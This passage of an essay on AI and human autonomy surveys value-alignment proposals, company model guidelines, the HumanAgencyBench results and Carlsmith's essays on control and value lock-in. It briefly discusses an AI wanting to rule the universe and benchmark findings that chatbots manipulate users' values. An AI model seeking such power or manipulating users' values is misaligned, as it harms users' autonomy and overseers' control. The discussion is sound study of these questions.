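Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that aligning each system with its operator isn't enough, and that institutions need aligning too. They want "thick" models of value, with enough structure to separate lasting values from passing wants and to represent goods that people share. They think free text is too vague for this and a utility function leaves out too much.

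A thick model might record that Ines wants to be able to stand by her important decisions, and that she presses "accept" mainly when she is tired. It could treat the life of Vera's building as something the neighbours share, which would be lost by adding up ten separate preferences. For Jonas, it could distinguish a wish to escape pain from a settled view about his life. But somebody has to decide which of a person's wants express her values, and a hedonist and a follower of Mill will decide differently about Ines. The two papers argue for a research programme, and neither tests a finished system on people in these situations.

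### Principles on paper

Companies that sell chatbots can't put off deciding how their models should behave until there is a theory of value, and several have written down their decisions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help.

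This is close to Prunkl's test of autonomy and has the same weakness in Ines's case, since she might reflect on her dependence and endorse it. The constitution gives more definite guidance about danger. If a legal activity threatens only the person asking about it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy, so the mountaineer would get advice about the route. If someone's life is at risk, as Jonas's is, Claude should always provide basic safety information or point him to emergency services.

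Tyrants need people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. The constitution applies this point, familiar from arguments about gradual disempowerment, to cases where one person gains power over others. Anthropic wants Claude, like those people, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Vera isn't trying to do that, and the constitution accepts that people seek an advantage in ordinary economic life, so Claude would probably help her, perhaps with a remark about her tenants.

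OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised several times during 2025. It gives users and developers a great deal of control within fixed limits, and tells models not to encourage or enable self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against responses that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. This guidance applies more directly to a lonely user than to Ines, whose dependence is mostly practical.

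Outsiders can read written principles and object to them. Such principles can also include distinctions that no simple formula captures, such as the difference between a dangerous hobby and a crisis. But the company that writes the principles can rewrite them, so a user's protection depends partly on the company's goodwill, which Pettit would regard as domination. The model may also fail to follow the principles.

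*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, tests how far chatbots support human agency. It scores models on whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores but the lowest for avoiding manipulation of the user's values. More capable models weren't consistently better, so developers can't assume that progress in other areas will also improve support for agency.

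Language models generated the test messages and graded the answers, which let the researchers run many tests, but the grades may reflect the models' biases. The scores also reward behaviour that some users don't want. For example, a model scores well for asking a clarifying question, though a nurse at the end of a double shift may just need the answer. The test also doesn't measure the effects of using a chatbot for two years, and evidence on dependence is scarcest for such long-term use. Even so, the test gives companies something to track besides user satisfaction.

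### When protecting values becomes control

Suppose that one of these methods worked, and developers could reliably give powerful AI systems whatever values they chose. They would then have a great deal of influence over how everybody else lived, including people not yet born. Joe Carlsmith, in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays, asks whether the attempt to secure good values could itself become oppressive. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.)

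Carlsmith traces the danger to an attitude he calls "deep atheism", which he associates with Yudkowsky and partly shares. A deep atheist doesn't expect nature to look after people or intelligence to make a mind good. Deep atheists also distrust competition, because it rewards power even when goodness is lost as a result. If nothing can be trusted to go well by itself, somebody has to steer events. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith adds that if small differences in values are as dangerous as the fragility argument implies, even your mother's values may be a threat, and you can fully trust only your own.

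Carlsmith finds this conclusion in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which says that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to install a "Gardener over the entire universe". Alexander acknowledges that central control could produce a dictator like Stalin. Carlsmith observes that, on this way of thinking, any capable agent would want to rule the universe, so an AI that wants to is at fault only for its ends, though people usually condemn it for wanting to rule at all.

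He doesn't conclude that the risk from AI is imaginary, since a belief can be true even if people might use it to justify terrible things. He distinguishes an agent that would accept power if doing so raised no ethical problems from one that is trying to become a dictator, and thinks it is misleading to say that both "want" power.

The worry about future people is older than AI. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that learned to shape human nature completely. It might leave its descendants wonderful machines, but it would already have determined how they would use them. Lewis called the few people in charge "conditioners". He thought earlier teachers passed on a morality that bound them too, and he compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. He compared the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

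Carlsmith accepts that AI could put some people in this position, but thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. He argues that choosing Bob isn't like breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps, because Alice doesn't exist and Bob is glad to be alive. Nor does it make Bob a slave that his maker knew what he would choose. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he picks joy because he loves it. On this view, the maker's freedom doesn't reduce Bob's, because freedom isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

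That is a good answer to Lewis about Bob, but most of the disputed cases are like Alice's, because a recommender or chatbot changes people who already have values of their own. Children fall somewhere between the two. Carlsmith describes a young child as partway between a lump of clay and a finished agent. Her parents can't avoid shaping her values by asking what she would endorse, because they have to give her some values before she can judge any.

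Making everyone like Bob would carry another risk, even if each of a billion Bobs were free. If joy turned out to be the wrong thing to aim for, there might be nobody left who was inclined to notice. This is the danger of value lock-in, in which one set of values is fixed so firmly that later people can't revise it. Mill's point about fallibility applies here, since a society can learn from experiments in living only if some people want to try them.

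Carlsmith's main remedy is to take seriously the parts of ethics that deal with people whose values differ from our own. If your neighbour spends his weekends listening to noise music in his back garden, you may think he could have a far better hobby, but you aren't entitled to go in and rearrange the garden. The boundary has limits, since he isn't allowed to torture anyone there, and people have centuries of practice in arguing about where those limits lie. Respecting boundaries also helps people with different aims live together without fighting. Carlsmith adds that people can enjoy meeting something they don't control, an enjoyment that a mind bent on optimising everything would miss.

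Carlsmith doesn't think letting go is always wise. His essays begin with Timothy Treadwell, an activist who lived gently among grizzly bears until one ate him. People were also right to eradicate smallpox, even though it was natural. Carlsmith accepts some deliberate influence over the future, including over the values of the agents who will live in it.

The boundaries also need defending. If developers and governments refused to shape the future at all, a dictator or an AI system with fewer scruples could decide it for everyone. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the ideal future. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. Such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, hold many moral views, keep many futures open and make big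 decisions carefully. His suggestions for keeping options open include preventing autocracy once AGI exists, making some commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the pace at which AI improves itself.

Each of these restricts somebody. Preventing autocracy means stopping would-be autocrats, and slowing AI development means limiting what companies may build. Germany's constitution does something similar on a smaller scale by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy. This makes Germans less free to change their constitution, but later voters keep the power to change nearly everything else.

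Protecting a process is different from fixing an outcome, but whoever protects the process needs enough power to defeat anyone who attacks it. A machine powerful enough to guarantee that the future stays open could also use that power to close off people's options, which is Sparrow's objection again. Spreading the power among courts, governments, companies and several AI systems makes that less likely, but also makes it harder to stop a determined attacker quickly.

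A society also can't keep every future open indefinitely. People who never settled other planets, extended their lives or decided what rights digital minds should have would be like the hovering copilot in Lunar Lander. Some of those decisions can't be undone, so however carefully people make them, they will limit the freedom of those who come later.
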